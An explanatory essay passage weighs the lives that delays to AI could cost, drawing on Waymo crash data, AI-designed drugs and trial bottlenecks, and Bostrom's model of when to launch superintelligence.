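Supporters of AI rules also reply that deaths from AI delay are much harder to establish than deaths from drug delay. Nobody can name the people who died waiting for a drug either, but researchers can estimate how many there were if they know four things:

- how much the drug reduces the risk of dying, as measured in a trial
- which patients it helps, and how many of them there are
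- when those patients could have had it without the regulator's delay
- what share of them would have taken it

The estimate is the number of patients a year, times the share who would have taken the drug, times the reduction in their risk, times the length of the delay in years. The estimates for beta blockers differ widely, mostly because critics disagree about the date.

### Driverless cars

The best evidence of this kind for AI comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (55 fewer).

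These figures come from a comparison with human crash rates, not a randomised trial. Waymo took the human rates from police records in the same cities, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32 percent of them go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

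Independent researchers have found a large benefit too. For IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted only crashes serious enough for a driver to report to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had, although Waymo's cars did worse than people in Austin. (Waymo's more recent figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes.)

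Deaths are harder to measure than injuries because they are rarer. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate there would have been only about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo's cars have driven. The cars also keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out, so they may not do as well on country roads.

Still, someone could reasonably estimate the harm from keeping these cars off the road. In an earlier update, Waymo calculated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, banning the fleet for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes. The number is small because the fleet was driving only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. A critic claiming thousands of deaths would have to show how quickly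 Waymo could have built more cars and how many people would have used them.

Waymo's record is a good argument against slow approval of driverless cars but a much weaker one against licensing frontier models, because a licensing law for general-purpose models would not have to cover a system that only drives.

### A drug in trials and a model nobody has used

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the drug's target protein and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after twelve weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out slightly less. Insilico began dosing patients in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. That trial has no final result yet, and nobody knows whether the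 drug helps people live longer.

Nobody can tell yet whether rentosertib works. Researchers know who has the disease it is meant to treat, so if it works they will be able to estimate how many deaths any delay in its approval caused, and if it fails, a delay will have caused none.

An unreleased general-purpose model meets none of the four conditions. Nobody has tested whether it saves lives, and nobody knows whose lives it would save or how many doctors and researchers would use it. Patients also would not get a treatment on the day the model was released.

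| Case | Measured effect | Known group | Date it could have been available | Uptake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timolol after heart attacks | Fewer deaths in a randomised trial | Heart attack survivors | Disputed | Partly known from later prescribing |
| Waymo | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Road users in its cities | Known where cars are ready but lack permission | Known for the existing fleet |
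| Rentosertib | None yet on survival | People with the lung disease | Unknown until trials end | Unknown |
| Unreleased general-purpose model | None | None | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why a model's release doesn't set the date of a cure

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi discuss an Anthropic model billed as helping researchers design drugs ten times faster. Epstein and Niazi don't expect drugs to reach patients ten times faster, in little more than one year instead of the current 10 to 15, because finding a molecule is only the first step and AI does little to shorten the work of proving that it helps patients.

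Suppose a drug takes twelve years, three to find the molecule and nine to test it, get it approved and start manufacturing it. Finding the molecule ten times faster would cut the total to 9.3 years. Rentosertib has followed roughly this pattern. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a molecule, and human testing began in 2021. The lead investigator of the Phase 3 trial expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, so testing and approval would take eight or nine years in total.

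If every later step takes as long as it would have anyway, releasing a model three months late delays a cure by three months, and anyone who dies in the meantime never benefits. But a late model may not delay cures if drugs already have to wait for trials. If AI systems propose 100 promising drugs a year and hospitals can test only 40, 180 drugs will be waiting after three years. Delaying the next model by three months might then mean 25 fewer proposals, but the hospitals would still test 40 drugs that year.

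In a forecast quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*, former White House adviser Dean Ball predicts that within a few years companies will announce dozens of new AI-designed drugs, but that Americans won't benefit because the FDA's backlog will be at a record high. If he's right, faster trials and reviews would save more lives than releasing the next model a few months sooner.

Epstein and Niazi think the FDA could safely drop some trials. For near copies of existing biological drugs, laboratory analysis can often show nearly everything a patient trial would. But they think a drug that treats Alzheimer's disease in an entirely new way would still need a proper trial, however confident the model's prediction was.

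### Where research is getting stuck

Some evidence suggests that the queue is already growing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on how people use Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But the researchers conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as running experiments and checking results.

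*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage over the past two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent. Among those who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work.

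These are scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, so it may include too many heavy users of AI. A growing backlog can also be a good sign, because a scientist with fifty ideas can test the best five. But the backlog suggests that researchers in many laboratories need something else more than a better source of ideas.

What limits the pace of research varies a lot by field. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much AI could speed up research. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports an estimated gain of about two times in computational fields with current models, and up to 16 times in the most favourable scenario. It also reports that laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. The larger figure assumes that AI takes over every step that isn't physical. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's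 *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), stresses that the study presents these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that 98 percent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the survey measured expectations rather than what AI had already done. It asked 250 people about an imaginary discovery that would otherwise take ten years, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

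### Why the benefits could still be large

Critics of AI rules can answer that benefits always look uncertain beforehand, as the benefits of beta blockers did in 1974. A regulator who counts only proven benefits will nearly always underestimate the benefits of a new technology, because people discover many of its best uses after they get it.

The argument from beta blockers is fair, but it relies on hindsight. Many other treatments looked as promising as beta blockers did in 1974 and then failed. Someone deciding at the time would have had to consider the average benefit of all these treatments, including the failures.

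The critics' argument gets stronger when a tool has many uses, as the 2026 newsletter essay pointed out. Suppose a model has 100 possible medical uses, each with a 5 percent chance of saving 10,000 lives a year. Any one use will probably fail, but the expected total is 50,000 lives a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 percent. Well-founded doubts about each use may therefore not justify dismissing the model.

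That calculation assumes the uses succeed or fail independently. If most of them depend on the same overloaded trial system, they could all be delayed together. The chance of getting no benefits for many years could then be much higher than 1 percent, even if the expected total is right.

AI might also relieve the bottleneck. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments remain the slowest step, AI can help scientists design a better next experiment by comparing a hypothesis with far more past results than any one person could. If a better model helped companies choose drug candidates, and two in ten won approval instead of one, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Delaying that model would then lead to more deaths, even if candidates still faced a long queue for trials.

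Alex Tabarrok suggests a quicker route in the *Marginal Revolution* post. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug off-label, so if AI finds a new use for an old drug, patients can benefit without waiting for the FDA. His example is dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that British researchers found could save people with severe COVID-19. Doctors began prescribing it within hours of the announcement. Tabarrok thinks a million people would probably have died if this use had first needed new FDA trials. But the announcement followed a large randomised trial, and an AI system's suggestion would usually need one too before doctors should rely on it.

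Results from 2026 make all this easier to believe than it was a few years ago. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, so it's no longer reasonable to say they can't do original research. In biology, Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system that identified a possible treatment for a leading cause of blindness. Robin and a similar Google DeepMind system did in hours what would usually take a research team weeks or months.

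Blekhman doubts this will speed up science soon. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. Codreanu told Hall that a proof can be checked against formal rules, whereas researchers have to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that it will produce excellent medical ideas, but weaker evidence about how soon those ideas will reach patients.

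### An uncertain benefit isn't zero

People who want AI rules should put a range on the benefits of AI, even though nobody has proved those benefits. Nobody has proved how much a given rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe either, yet supporters reasonably multiply a rough guess at that reduction by the number of lives at stake.

Suppose AI will eventually prevent 6 million deaths a year, a tenth of the present total, and a rule holds back an important model for three months. If every cure arrives three months late as a result, the delay causes 1.5 million deaths. If the queue for trials determines when cures arrive, the delay causes none. Someone who gives the first case a 10 percent chance should expect 150,000 deaths from the delay, and someone who gives it 1 percent should expect 15,000. Exempting narrow scientific AI from the rule would lower both estimates.

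A rule that caused even 15,000 deaths and had no benefit would be terrible. But a rule that caused 150,000 deaths would still be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 53,000, since extinction would kill 8 billion people. The useful argument is therefore about which steps would have to wait for the model and for how long.

### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), is the most detailed attempt to weigh lives lost by waiting against the risk of going ahead. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for someone with a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

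He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 more years to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a chance *x* of failure, launching gives people an average of 1,400(1 − *x*) more years, which is greater than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

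The figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. That is still very high, but few people would say a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is clearly worth taking.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting, about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes, but safety research reduces the risk of a failed launch by a fixed percentage. These are some of the best waiting times in his basic model:

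| Yearly reduction in risk | 5 percent risk at the start | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Under his formula, people should launch once the risk of killing everyone falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. That threshold is about 19 percent if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and about 3.4 percent if it falls by 50 percent a year.

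The waiting times can change greatly with the assumptions. Bostrom also tries valuing each future year of life 3 percent less than the year before. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, this discount raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. Adding the assumption that life after a successful launch would be twice as good reduces it to zero again.

In Bostrom's model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, though he says elsewhere in the paper that medical advances from slightly weaker AI would probably come slowly because of clinical trials. Adding a fixed ten-year wait between the launch of superintelligence and the cures would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97.1 to 96.4 percent. His argument would be weakened more if the date of the cures didn't depend on the launch date, because delaying the launch would then lead to far fewer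 deaths.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people already alive. One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that people care about things the model leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth and was examining one part of a complicated question. A third commenter defended the focus on living people, arguing that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants.

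Including future generations makes a great difference to how much risk is acceptable. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that is far below 97 percent. He also called any such estimate very speculative. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

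Bostrom's practical advice is less extreme than one might expect from the 97 percent figure. He would move quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system. He warns that a badly run pause could become permanent, or could move AI work into the military or to less careful countries. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

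He finds that tests are worth having, even crude ones that can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. In one of his eight scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people can launch early when the results are good. In another, it lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight, provided the decision-maker acts on the results.
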